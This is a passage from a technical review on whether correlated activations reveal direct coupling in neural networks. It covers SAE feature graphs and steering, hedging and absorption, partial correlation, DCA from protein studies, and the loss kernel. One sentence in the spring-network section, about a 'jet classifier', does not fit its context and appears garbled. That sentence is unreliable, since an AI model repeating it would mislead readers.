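where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation and each $a$ lists a feature's activations on the tokens of that one prompt.

Some features fire in almost any text. Deng and colleagues removed every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and then every feature with no edges left. The remaining features formed separate connected groups, which they call modules or components.

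To find which modules mattered, the researchers set all the features in one module to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Typically two or three modules had a much larger effect than the others. For the prompt about China, the model originally gave Beijing a probability of 97%. With the China module set to zero, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, which are also capitals. With the module for capital cities set to zero, its top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none of them above 12%.

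Deng and colleagues then steered the model. They set the module for one concept, such as China, to zero and amplified the module for another by raising each of its features by a fixed proportion of its highest recorded activation. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way, the model answered a question about China's capital with Abuja, at a probability of 87%. They could also replace the relation, such as "capital city", or both at once. For these tests they used a new question format without examples, so the modules had to work outside the prompts that produced them. Steering succeeded when the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified module:

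| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries (capital, currency, language) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words (Spanish, French, German) | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of 8 verbs (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalization, first letter) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On the country task, the larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar results of 93%, 97% and 92%. Most concept modules started in the first layer, while relation modules were concentrated in later layers.

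The verbs were much harder to steer. Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked, while steering towards the first letter worked in 81% of cases. Deng and colleagues point out that a request for a synonym has no single correct answer and that almost any verb has a past tense, so the model may not have a dedicated group of features for these relations. Some concept modules were also unreliable. Replacing a verb with "possess" succeeded in 6% of cases and replacing one with "sink" in 20%. Two attempts to get the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the "sink" module represented words starting with s.

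Many failures on relations were unintelligible or unrelated to the prompt. Setting the verb modules to zero also lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 100% to 73% on the country questions and to 64% on translation. Setting the country modules to zero had a far more specific effect, leaving accuracy at 100% on the verb task and 93% on translation.

The success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues chose the modules by hand and picked the steering strength that scored best on the same tests they report. Success at replacing one country with another fell from 96% at a strength of 0.10 to 54% at 0.20.

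### What the steering results leave open

The experiments show that the modules affect the answer, but not that the features in a module influence each other, since Deng and colleagues never removed one feature and measured the effect on another. If ten unconnected features each raised the score for Abuja a little, amplifying all ten would still move the answer further than amplifying one.

Deng and colleagues compared each module with the single feature that had the largest effect. On the country task, the single features achieved 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together, while the modules achieved 96%, 93% and 90%. They conclude that the model distributes a concept over many features. That is plausible, but a module also changes the model's activations more in total than one feature does. Comparing a module with an equally large group of uncorrelated features that have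 similar individual effects could show whether the correlations contribute anything.

Choosing adjacent layers creates a further problem, because the residual stream carries information forward from one to the next. Suppose that two SAE features measure the same direction, one before a layer's update and the other after it. If the update does not change the residual stream along this direction, the two activations are equal on every token. Removing the first would remove the second, but only because both measure the same signal. A chain of features through twenty layers could likewise be repeated measurements of one signal.

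Two features can also correlate because an earlier layer produced both. Suppose an early layer writes two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$, whenever the text mentions China. If the SAE at one layer picks up only $u$ and the SAE at the next picks up only $v$, their activations correlate perfectly, yet removing $u$ leaves $v$ in place. The graph would contain the same edge if the layer had computed the second feature from the first.

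The correlations are also computed from very few observations. The prompt about China's capital has roughly 32 tokens, if each word and full stop counts as one. Two features that fire only on "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever the size of their activations. If one also fires half as strongly on another token, the correlation falls to 0.89 and the edge disappears. For features this sparse, a threshold of 0.9 mostly selects pairs that respond to the same word. Many pairs could match this way, since 32 tokens can yield up to 160 features per layer and therefore up to 25,600 pairs between two layers.

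Deng and colleagues found that the main China modules from the prompts about capitals and currencies were identical, which would be unlikely if the edges were noise. But both prompts contain the word "China", so the modules could match because the features influence each other or because they all respond to that word. A better test would use longer, more varied texts in which some of the China features fire without the others.

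### How an autoencoder can blend or split features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that correlations between features can distort the features an SAE learns. An SAE usually has room for fewer features than the model uses. When it has no room for one of them, it can reduce its error by mixing part of that feature into another that tends to occur with it. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging.

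The first experiment used artificial activations made from two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE that could learn only one feature. When the two directions occurred independently, the SAE feature matched $f_1$. When $f_2$ occurred only together with $f_1$, the SAE feature also contained about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$. When $f_2$ was less likely in the presence of $f_1$, the SAE feature contained a negative amount of $f_2$. When $f_2$ was more likely with $f_1$ but also occurred without it, a strong enough penalty on activity prevented the mixing. An SAE with room for two features recovered both directions under this looser positive correlation and under the negative one.

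The mixing follows from the squared error that training minimizes. In one of their examples, the activation is $f_1$ on 30% of inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ on 10%, and zero on the rest. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the SAE's single direction leans from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. Without a sparsity penalty, the expected error is

$$L(\theta) = 0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the SAE matches $f_1$ exactly, and the error is 0.100 because it misses $f_2$. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees. Compared with $\theta = 0$, this blended direction is slightly worse on the common inputs but much better on the rarer ones.

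To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 features. They added 64 new features to each trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. If an old feature had contained part of a new one, it should lose that part. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even in the widest it was more than random directions would explain. In a separate test, they added one feature, which responded to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets.

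Hedging could explain part of the match between co-occurrence and geometry that Li and colleagues found in the same layer of the same model. If two features both tend to occur with a third that the SAE has no room for, their SAE directions may both shift towards the third feature's direction. This could make them similar even if the model's own directions for the two features were perpendicular. Correlations in the training data may also shape the model's own directions, and neither study separates the two effects.

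A wider SAE reduces hedging but makes a different error, called absorption, more likely. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active features, the SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature inactive on that word. Both features are present in the model whenever the word is "short", but only the specific one fires in the SAE, so a co-occurrence graph would miss the relation between them entirely.

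Clusters shrink as SAEs get wider. Clarke and colleagues suggest this is because more specific features fire more independently, but absorption could produce the same trend by silencing general features. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors with a nested SAE, whose smaller inner parts must also reconstruct the activations on their own. Balancing the errors improved most of their benchmark scores, but they do not expect it to remove either error completely.

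The type of SAE can also affect how features are related. A top-k SAE allows only a fixed number of active features per token. As Bolik and colleagues note, activating new features in such an SAE necessarily switches others off, so two features can be negatively related because of this limit alone.

Features are harder to recover when they are more strongly correlated. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies a level of co-occurrence above which its training algorithm no longer recovers every feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested how well several methods identify four known properties of sentences: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used a hidden common cause to correlate pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and science. Most methods performed worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5.

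Mueller and colleagues also found that SAEs spread each property over many features. Predictions of a property kept improving noticeably until at least ten features were used. Some of the features that Deng and colleagues grouped together may therefore be pieces of one variable that the SAE split. If so, their correlation is not evidence of how separate parts of the model interact.

Most features, by contrast, were related to only one property, so the correlations suggested that researchers could adjust each property separately. But when Mueller and colleagues steered individual features, they usually changed several properties at once, even though the features affected separate subspaces of the model's activations.

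## Can direct coupling be told apart from indirect correlation?

Two units may correlate because one acts on the other, because a signal passes through units in between, or because something else drives both. If researchers have recorded the other units, they can subtract the correlation those units account for and look at what is left. This works well for predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, but much less well for the activations of an artificial network, because the same input determines all of them.

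### Chains and common causes

Suppose that unit A drives unit B, B drives unit C, and no link joins A and C. All three are standardised, meaning that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$B = 0.8A + 0.6\,\varepsilon_B, \qquad C = 0.8B + 0.6\,\varepsilon_C.$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise, also with variance 1. A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C. A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a graph of the strongest correlations could easily include an edge between them.

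Partial correlation removes the part that B explains. It uses a straight line to predict A from B, does the same for C, and then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. This is equivalent to

$$\rho_{AC\mid B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.36} = 0.$$

Suppose instead that B is a common cause that drives both A and C with a strength of 0.8. The three correlations are the same as in the chain, so the partial correlation between A and C is again 0. The partial correlation correctly rules out a direct link between A and C in both cases, but it cannot show which network produced the data.

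If nobody recorded B, its effect can't be subtracted and the correlation stays at 0.64. More data would not help, because the estimate would only get closer to 0.64.

Subtracting a unit can also create a dependence. Let A and C be independent with variance 1, and let both drive B through $B = 0.6A + 0.6C + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 0.28. A and C are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given B is −0.56. If B is high and A is low, C is probably high, since something must have raised B. Direct coupling is usually defined as the dependence that remains after accounting for the other measured units, so A and C count as directly coupled here, although neither acts on the other. In a layered network, this can happen whenever the subtracted units include one from a later layer.

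### The inverse covariance matrix

Researchers can calculate the partial correlations among many units at once by inverting the covariance matrix. For the chain, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and its inverse $P$ are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0\\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22\\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

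The entry for A and C is 0.64 in the first matrix and 0 in the second. The partial correlation of any two units, given all the others, is

$$\rho_{ij\mid\text{rest}} = \frac{-P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}\,P_{jj}}}.$$

For A and B this gives 0.62. The reciprocal of the first diagonal entry, 1/2.78 = 0.36, is the share of A's variance that B and C cannot predict.

If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, a zero in $P$ means that the two corresponding units are independent given the others. For other distributions, it only means that no linear relation remains between them after accounting for the others.

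The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the data along its eigenvectors. Inverting the matrix replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so a direction with a variance of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. The directions along which the data vary least therefore have the greatest influence on the estimated couplings, and they are also the hardest to measure accurately.

### How direct coupling analysis finds contacts in proteins

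The best-known success of this approach comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one can sometimes offset a harmful mutation at the other, so the amino acids at the two positions vary together across many related species. Cocco, Monasson and Weigt (2012), in *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins*, explain that correlations alone are a poor guide to contacts because if position $i$ interacts with $j$, and $j$ with $k$, then $i$ and $k$ also correlate.

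Direct coupling analysis (DCA) starts from an alignment, a table with one related protein in each row and one position in each column. It counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position and how often each pair of amino acids occurs at each pair of positions. Many probability distributions over whole sequences would reproduce these counts. DCA picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that fits and therefore the one that adds the least structure of its own. It has the form

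$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} e_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_i h_i(a_i)\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, $h_i$ describes the preferences of a single position, and $e_{ij}$ is the direct coupling between two positions. In this model a correlation between $i$ and $k$ can arise through $j$ alone, with $e_{ik}$ equal to zero.

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible sequence, and there are about $10^{65}$ for a protein with only 50 positions. A common approximation avoids the sum by setting the couplings to the negated entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which takes a desktop computer seconds or minutes.

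Cocco and colleagues report that the strongest couplings predict contacts very accurately, whereas raw correlations have had limited success. Biologists have used the predicted contacts to work out how whole proteins fold. The main statistical danger is overfitting, because a model can have 1 million to 100 million coupling parameters, while an alignment contains only 1,000 to 100,000 sequences.

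They also compared DCA with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and discards the rest. Some of the discarded directions were important for predicting contacts. Those with the smallest variances typically involved only a few positions, which were usually in close contact. This makes sense because two positions that constrain each other rule out certain combinations, and a combination that rarely occurs contributes little variance.

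### Groups of positions that vary together

Statistical coupling analysis (SCA) instead looks for groups of positions that vary together, without trying to separate direct from indirect correlations. It multiplies each covariance by weights that favour conserved positions, where evolution has allowed little change. It then takes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The positions with large entries in one of these eigenvectors form a "sector". The functional networks that Liu and colleagues extracted from language models are loosely similar to sectors.

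Sectors often correspond to a protein's function, but they can also reflect ancestry. Two positions can correlate simply because two old mutations occurred on the same branch of the proteins' family tree. Dietler, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of phylogeny on the inference of functional sectors*, simulated this common cause. Their artificial proteins had 200 positions, 20 of which formed a sector that strongly affected a trait under selection. They generated 2,048 sequences from one ancestor through 11 rounds of branching. When the sequences were closely related, with only five mutations on each branch, the large SCA eigenvalues looked the same with and without selection.

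A method called ICOD (inverse covariance off-diagonal) was more robust. It inverts the covariance matrix, sets the diagonal of the inverse to zero and takes the leading eigenvector of the result. In the simulation, the trait was a weighted sum of all the positions, and selection kept it near a fixed value. The sum therefore varied little, which put the signal among the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, while ancestry mostly affected the largest.

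Dietler and colleagues then tested the methods on 30 natural protein families for which experiments had measured the effects of mutations. ICOD and conservation were the best at finding functionally important positions. Conservation describes each position separately, without using correlations, so we should credit correlations for a co-variation method's success only if it outperforms conservation.

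### A comparison on networks with a known function

DCA and SCA seemed to disagree about allostery, in which a molecule that binds at one site of a protein changes what happens at a distant site. SCA studies had found sectors that stretch between such sites, but DCA studies had found no statistical evidence of long-range couplings. Bravi, Ravasio and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Coupling Analysis of Epistasis in Allosteric Materials*, tested both methods on artificial systems in which they could measure the effect of every change.

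Each system was a flat network of springs with 408 places where a spring could be present or absent. Simulated evolution rearranged the springs until binding at one site made binding at the opposite site much easier. Bravi and colleagues evolved 135,000 networks, each from its own starting point, so that common ancestry could not cause correlations. They recorded each network as a row of zeros and ones, which gave them the equivalent of a protein alignment.

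They then measured how much performance $F$ fell after a mutation at place $i$, at place $j$, and at both. Calling these losses $\Delta F_i$, $\Delta F_j$ and $\Delta F_{ij}$, they defined epistasis as

$$\Delta\Delta F_{ij} = \Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j.$$

This comparison revealed the coupling between the two heads of the jet classifier. If its result is zero, neither change affects the other's importance.

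DCA predicted very well how harmful single mutations were. It also reproduced the average epistasis between nearby places, but strongly underestimated it between distant ones. The distant places hardly correlated at all, so the alignment contained little pairwise information about their relation. Insufficient data cannot explain the underestimate, since there were more than 300 times as many networks as places.

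SCA did not predict epistasis better than DCA at either short or long range, although its performance differed less between the two. ICOD was the best of these methods at long range. But a much simpler rule, which scores each pair by the smaller of the harms DCA predicts for its two single mutations, identified most of the strong long-range pairs. The rule works because the strongest epistasis occurred between positions that were each essential, so once one mutation had destroyed the function, a second could do little further harm.

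Bravi and colleagues explain the failure with a toy system of eight units that can be 0 or 1, split into two halves of two pairs each. A half works if both units in at least one of its pairs are 1, and the system works only if both halves do. Each half has 7 working states, so the system has 49. A mutation in the first half can make a unit in the second half irrelevant. Units in different halves therefore have 0.43 times as much epistasis as two units in the same pair, but their correlation across the 49 working states is 0.

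The paper reports a DCA coupling of 0.40 between the halves, compared with 1.18 within a pair. An exact fit should give 0 between the halves, which are statistically independent because any working state of one can occur with any working state of the other. The toy system therefore supports the argument even more strongly than the reported numbers suggest.

Experiments on a real protein show the same pattern, though less clearly. Bravi and colleagues compared DCA's predictions with published measurements of epistasis in a nine-position segment of the PDZ domain, a common protein module. The correlation was 0.69 for pairs of positions less than 8 ångströms apart and 0.48 for more distant pairs. Nine positions make only 36 pairs, so the difference may be partly due to chance. SCA captured more of the epistasis than DCA did in the original analysis of this protein, but not in the spring networks,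 so neither method is better in general.

### The input as a common cause of every activation

An alignment compares thousands of different proteins, all of which work. The closest equivalent for a neural network would be many different sets of weights that all perform well. Researchers who correlate activations instead keep one set of weights and vary the inputs.

In a deterministic feedforward network, the same input always produces the same activations, so all variation in the activations, and hence all correlation between them, comes from the inputs. There are no noise terms like those in the chain above, so whatever makes B differ from 0.8A must come from another part of the input. The input is a common cause of every unit, including units with no path between them.

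A small linear network shows what follows from this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two input features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$. Neuron A copies $x_1$, neuron D copies $x_2$, and neuron B adds A's activation to $x_2$. A therefore feeds B with a weight of 1 and has no connection to D. The correlation between A and D is $r$, and the correlation between A and B is $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. Three datasets would give these results:

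| Correlation of the two input features | A and B (connected) | A and D (unconnected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| −0.98 | 0.10 | −0.98 |

The weights are the same in every row. In the last one, the unconnected pair has by far the stronger correlation.

Although researchers know the input exactly, they can't account for all of it as they accounted for B in the chain. With the whole input fixed, no activation varies, so there is nothing to correlate. They can fix only part of the input, for instance by comparing activations on the same word in many different sentences. This would remove the word itself as a common cause, but the rest of the text would still affect the activations.

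### When one unit duplicates another

Partial correlation has a further problem in artificial networks, because some units are exact functions of others. Suppose that B always equals A. Their correlation matrix consists entirely of ones, its determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and it has no inverse. For a third unit C that correlates with both at $\rho$, the partial correlation of A and C given B is

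$$\frac{\rho - 1 \times \rho}{\sqrt{(1 - 1^2)(1-\rho^2)}} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The formula fails because the activations alone do not determine which units C depends on. If A and B are equal on every input, C has the same activations whether it is 2A, 2B or A + B. Setting A to zero would distinguish the three cases: C would fall to zero, stay the same or halve, respectively.

Exact relations of this kind are built into transformers. The residual stream is a running sum, so any covariance matrix that includes the stream and all its parts has no inverse, however much text the researcher uses. Small samples cause the same problem. A prompt about China's capital has about 32 tokens, so a covariance matrix estimated from it cannot be inverted if it includes more than about 31 features.

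Software often returns an answer anyway. Rounding errors can make the matrix barely invertible, and the resulting couplings may be huge and meaningless. Researchers can also stabilise the calculation with a penalty on large coefficients. If they predict C from A and B and penalise the squares of the coefficients, the method gives A and B equal coefficients. If they penalise the absolute values, every pair of non-negative coefficients with the same sum is equally good, so the software's choice is arbitrary. Either way, the result depends on the method and not on which unit C reads.

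### Dependence between networks that have no connection

*Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) provides an extreme example of dependence without coupling. Feng and colleagues studied networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset. Such a network gives each photograph one score per category. Feng and colleagues asked whether the score for one category is nearly a weighted sum of the scores for a few others.

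To find the weights, they solve

$$\min_{\theta:\ \theta_i = -1}\; E\Big[\Big(\sum_j \theta_j f_j(x)\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the score for category $j$ on image $x$. Because $\theta_i$ is fixed at −1, the first term is the squared error of predicting score $i$ from the others. The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer categories in the sum.

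In the examples Feng and colleagues show, the scores for three or four categories were enough to predict the score for another. The method also worked between separately trained networks with different architectures. For example, the scores for guinea pig, broccoli and corn from Swin, a transformer, predicted ResNet-50's score for hamster. The average errors in the two cross-network examples were 1.8% and 3.9%. Replacing the original score with the predicted one lowered accuracy on images of the predicted category from 96% to 94% in one example and from 100% to 94% in the other.

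No signal passes between the two networks, so changing Swin's score for broccoli could not affect ResNet-50. The dependence has common causes, since both networks receive the same photographs and learned from the same labelled images. Feng and colleagues interpret the dependencies within one network as a strong intrinsic connection between its hidden units. The result across networks undermines that interpretation, because equally simple formulas can relate scores that have no direct connection.

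The odd choice of predictors may also mean little, because the method can choose among hundreds of scores and may find a combination that fits even if broccoli and hamsters have nothing in common for either network. The calculation also does not subtract each score's mean, so two scores that were always close to 5 would predict each other almost perfectly even if they never rose or fell together. Part of the accuracy may therefore come from stable averages rather than co-variation.

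Feng and colleagues also had trouble with near-duplicates. The measure they derive for a category's redundancy is the determinant of the full matrix of score products divided by the determinant without that category. This equals the reciprocal of a diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, like the 0.36 in the chain example. They could not calculate it accurately for most categories. The matrix had directions with almost no variation, so tiny numerical errors could greatly change the result, and the computer often returned no number.

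Pairs of separately trained networks could serve as a baseline. Units in different networks cannot be coupled, so correlations between them show how much dependence shared inputs and training data can produce without any coupling.

### False connections despite unlimited data

The methods described so far can mistake correlation for direct coupling even with ample data and a recording of every unit. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) gave inference methods unlimited data from every cell in circuits of neurons that feed back on each other. Even sophisticated methods were biased towards finding connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected.

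The bias appears when the fitted model differs from how the network works, a mismatch that Das and Fiete consider inevitable for real systems. A good model should "explain away" the correlation between two unconnected neurons through the neurons that drive them both. A wrong model accounts for only part of that correlation, and the rest appears as a direct connection.

A change to the common-cause example shows this. Let B follow a standard normal distribution and drive A and C through a rectifier, a function used in many artificial networks that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $G$ be the rectified signal, standardised, and let A and C each be $0.8G$ plus independent noise. A and C correlate at 0.64, as before, but B correlates with $G$ at only 0.86 because the rectifier removes the variation in B's negative values. The partial correlation of A and C given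 B is now 0.32, although B is their only common cause and the researcher has recorded it perfectly. If the links were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the false partial correlation would be just 0.03. This illustrates why Das and Fiete warn particularly about strongly connected networks.

Researchers know the equations of an artificial network, so they could avoid the mismatch. But anyone who uses the exact equations already has the weights and does not need to infer them from correlations. Researchers who use partial correlation as a shortcut should expect the most false links where correlations are strongest, which is also where they tend to look. Deng and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 0.9.

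Das and Fiete propose changing the data instead of the model. They use a simple signal to suppress the neurons, which pushes the circuit far from its usual activity, then record what happens shortly afterwards. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) points out that researchers do not need to design and track a separate disturbance for each neuron. In a passage from the study quoted by Medical Xpress (2020), Das and Fiete write that with enough such data, even a simple correlation could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. Their 2019 preprint, an earlier version of the study, also suggested injecting strong noise. They present the approach as promising but not guaranteed to work.

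The remedy does not carry over directly to a feedforward network, which has no feedback within a single pass and no equilibrium to depart from. Injecting noise, which is already a form of intervention, might work instead. If a researcher adds independent noise to each unit, the units vary for reasons other than the input, and a downstream unit that varies with the noise added to A must depend on A.

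Chen and Yang (2024), in *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks*, suggest a different safeguard. They apply the maximum-entropy principle to the order in which neurons fire, not only to which ones fire together. For three neurons $i$, $j$ and $k$, they define the effect of $j$ on $i$ as

$$w_{j,i} = \ln\frac{\text{rate at which } i \text{ starts firing when } j \text{ is active and } k \text{ silent}}{\text{rate at which } i \text{ starts firing when both are silent}}.$$

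The method then calculates the same ratio with $k$ active throughout. The two results may differ in size but should have the same sign, and opposite signs suggest that the coupling is spurious. In simulations of three connected neurons, the method recovered which connections excite and which inhibit. The check assumes that a real influence does not change sign with context. That may be false for an artificial network in which one unit reverses the effect of another, so the check could reject some genuine couplings.

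### Units that nobody recorded

The unmeasured common cause is the most familiar problem in this field. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, give a formula for the error it causes when researchers infer directed influences from recordings over time. They train a network to estimate the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the recorded activity would make it more probable. They then multiply the score's value for one neuron at an earlier time by its value for another at a later time and average the products.

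If the recording includes every neuron, and the noise simply adds to the activity, these averages reveal the average direct influence of each neuron on each other one. If it includes only a subset $O$, and the noise in recorded and unrecorded neurons is uncorrelated, the result is

$$\tilde M = -\,\Omega_{OO}^{-1}\,E[F_{OO}] + \text{bias}.$$

Here $F_{OO}$ contains the direct influences among the recorded neurons and $\Omega_{OO}$ is the covariance of their noise. The bias depends on how much the scores at the two times still vary together once the recorded activity is known. It disappears if the unrecorded neurons are independent of the recorded ones, which is rarely true in a brain.

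Knowing the order of events is not enough to tell direct coupling from indirect correlation. If an unobserved neuron drives A immediately and C a moment later, A's activity will predict C's, and a method that relies on timing may falsely detect an influence of A on C.

Kinger and colleagues tested the method on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers can reliably identify 189 in the head and 42 in the tail, so the unrecorded part is much smaller than in most animals. Agreement with the worm's anatomical wiring was modest. The probability that the method scored a real connection above an unconnected pair was 0.581, hardly better than the 0.576 of ordinary Pearson correlation, and guessing would give 0.5. The same probability was 0.83 in a simulated network of 20 neurons, all of them recorded. In the worm, the method was better than Pearson correlation at ranking connections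 by strength, with a rank correlation with the anatomical data of 0.202 compared with 0.106.

Hidden neurons may explain part of this gap, but the worm recordings also contain only four images per second, too few to separate fast signals. Anatomy is an imperfect standard because worm neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread without synapses. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) reports that a graph neural network improves the inference even when part of the circuit is missing from the recording, but the improved estimate can still be biased.

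Researchers can record every activation of an artificial network, but unobserved common causes are still a problem when they analyse only some layers, only the MLP neurons, or a set of SAE features. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and whatever it misses can still drive two of the features it finds. Researchers can measure this remainder by subtracting the reconstructed activations from the originals. They could then include its main directions as additional units and check which of the apparent direct couplings between features remain.

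## What does it show when the losses on two inputs vary together?

When researchers vary the weights instead of the inputs, the input is no longer a common cause of everything they measure. The slightly altered copies of the trained network are like the related proteins in an alignment, since each is a variant that still works.

Losses that rise and fall together across these copies suggest that the network uses some of the same weights for both inputs. A lack of correlation is weaker evidence that it uses different weights, because two losses can be uncorrelated even when they depend on exactly the same weights. The result also depends on how far the researcher lets the weights move.

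### Why many settings of the weights work equally well

If a neuron applies a rectifier to its input, doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Many other weight changes also preserve the output, so the exact value of one weight may be an accident of training. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if its weights can change in many ways without changing the function it computes.

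Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such models. Instead of examining only the trained weights $w^*$, it studies the whole region of weights whose loss is nearly as low:

$$W_\varepsilon = \{\,w : L(w) - L(w^*) < \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The shape of this region can differ greatly between models with the same number of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two losses that each have two weights. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the loss is zero along both axes, and the area near the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Dividing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by 16 therefore divides the first area by 16 but the second by only 2. The exponent, 1 or 1/4, is the local learning coefficient. A lower value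 means more nearby weights work almost as well.

### How to draw weights from the low-loss region

A large network has far too many weights for anyone to map this region completely, so researchers draw random samples from a probability distribution that favours it:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w)\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on training example $i$. The first factor, which comes from statistical physics, makes weights less probable as the training loss rises, and $\beta$ sets how quickly. The second factor keeps the samples near $w^*$, more tightly when $\gamma$ is larger. Without it, the samples could move to solutions that the training run never reached. The product is a local Gibbs distribution.

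The usual way to sample from it is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

where $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ training examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. Researchers usually run several of these sequences, or chains, and evaluate the network on all the inputs of interest at each step they keep.

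Researchers often discard the first steps of each sampling chain. The training loss is lowest at the start, so the losses on most inputs rise together as the weights move away from their starting values. This shared drift could make unrelated inputs look coupled.

### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the kernel as the covariance between the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ when $w$ follows this distribution:

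$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim p}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big].$$

The normalised form, $R(z,z')$, is the Pearson correlation between the two losses. The diagonal entry $K(z,z)$ is the variance of the loss on $z$, which measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights. Neither input has to come from the training data.

Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance is zero under strict conditions. Suppose that the weights fall into two separate sets, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and that the training data fall into two tasks. The loss on every example of task A depends only on $w_A$, and the loss on every example of task B depends only on $w_B$. The total loss is then a sum, $L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$. The squared distance from $w^*$ is also a sum of a part for each set. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the distribution factorises:

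$$p(w_A, w_B) = p_A(w_A)\,p_B(w_B).$$

The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, so any function of one has zero covariance with any function of the other. Hence $K(z,z') = 0$ whenever $z$ belongs to task A and $z'$ to task B.

The converse is false, as a network with two weights shows. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent Gaussian weights with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

| Loss on one input | Loss on the other | Weights in common | Correlation |
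|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | $b^2$ | none | 0 |
| $a^2$ | $a^2+b^2$ | $a$ | 0.71 |
| $(a+b)^2$ | $(a-b)^2$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0 |

The variances of $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 2. In the second row, the covariance is 2 and the variances are 2 and 4, so the correlation is $2/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.71. In the third row, both losses contain $a^2+b^2$, which contributes 4 to the covariance, and $2ab$ with opposite signs, which contributes −4. The covariance is therefore zero, although both losses depend on both weights. This means zero covariance does not prove that a network handles two inputs by separate mechanisms.

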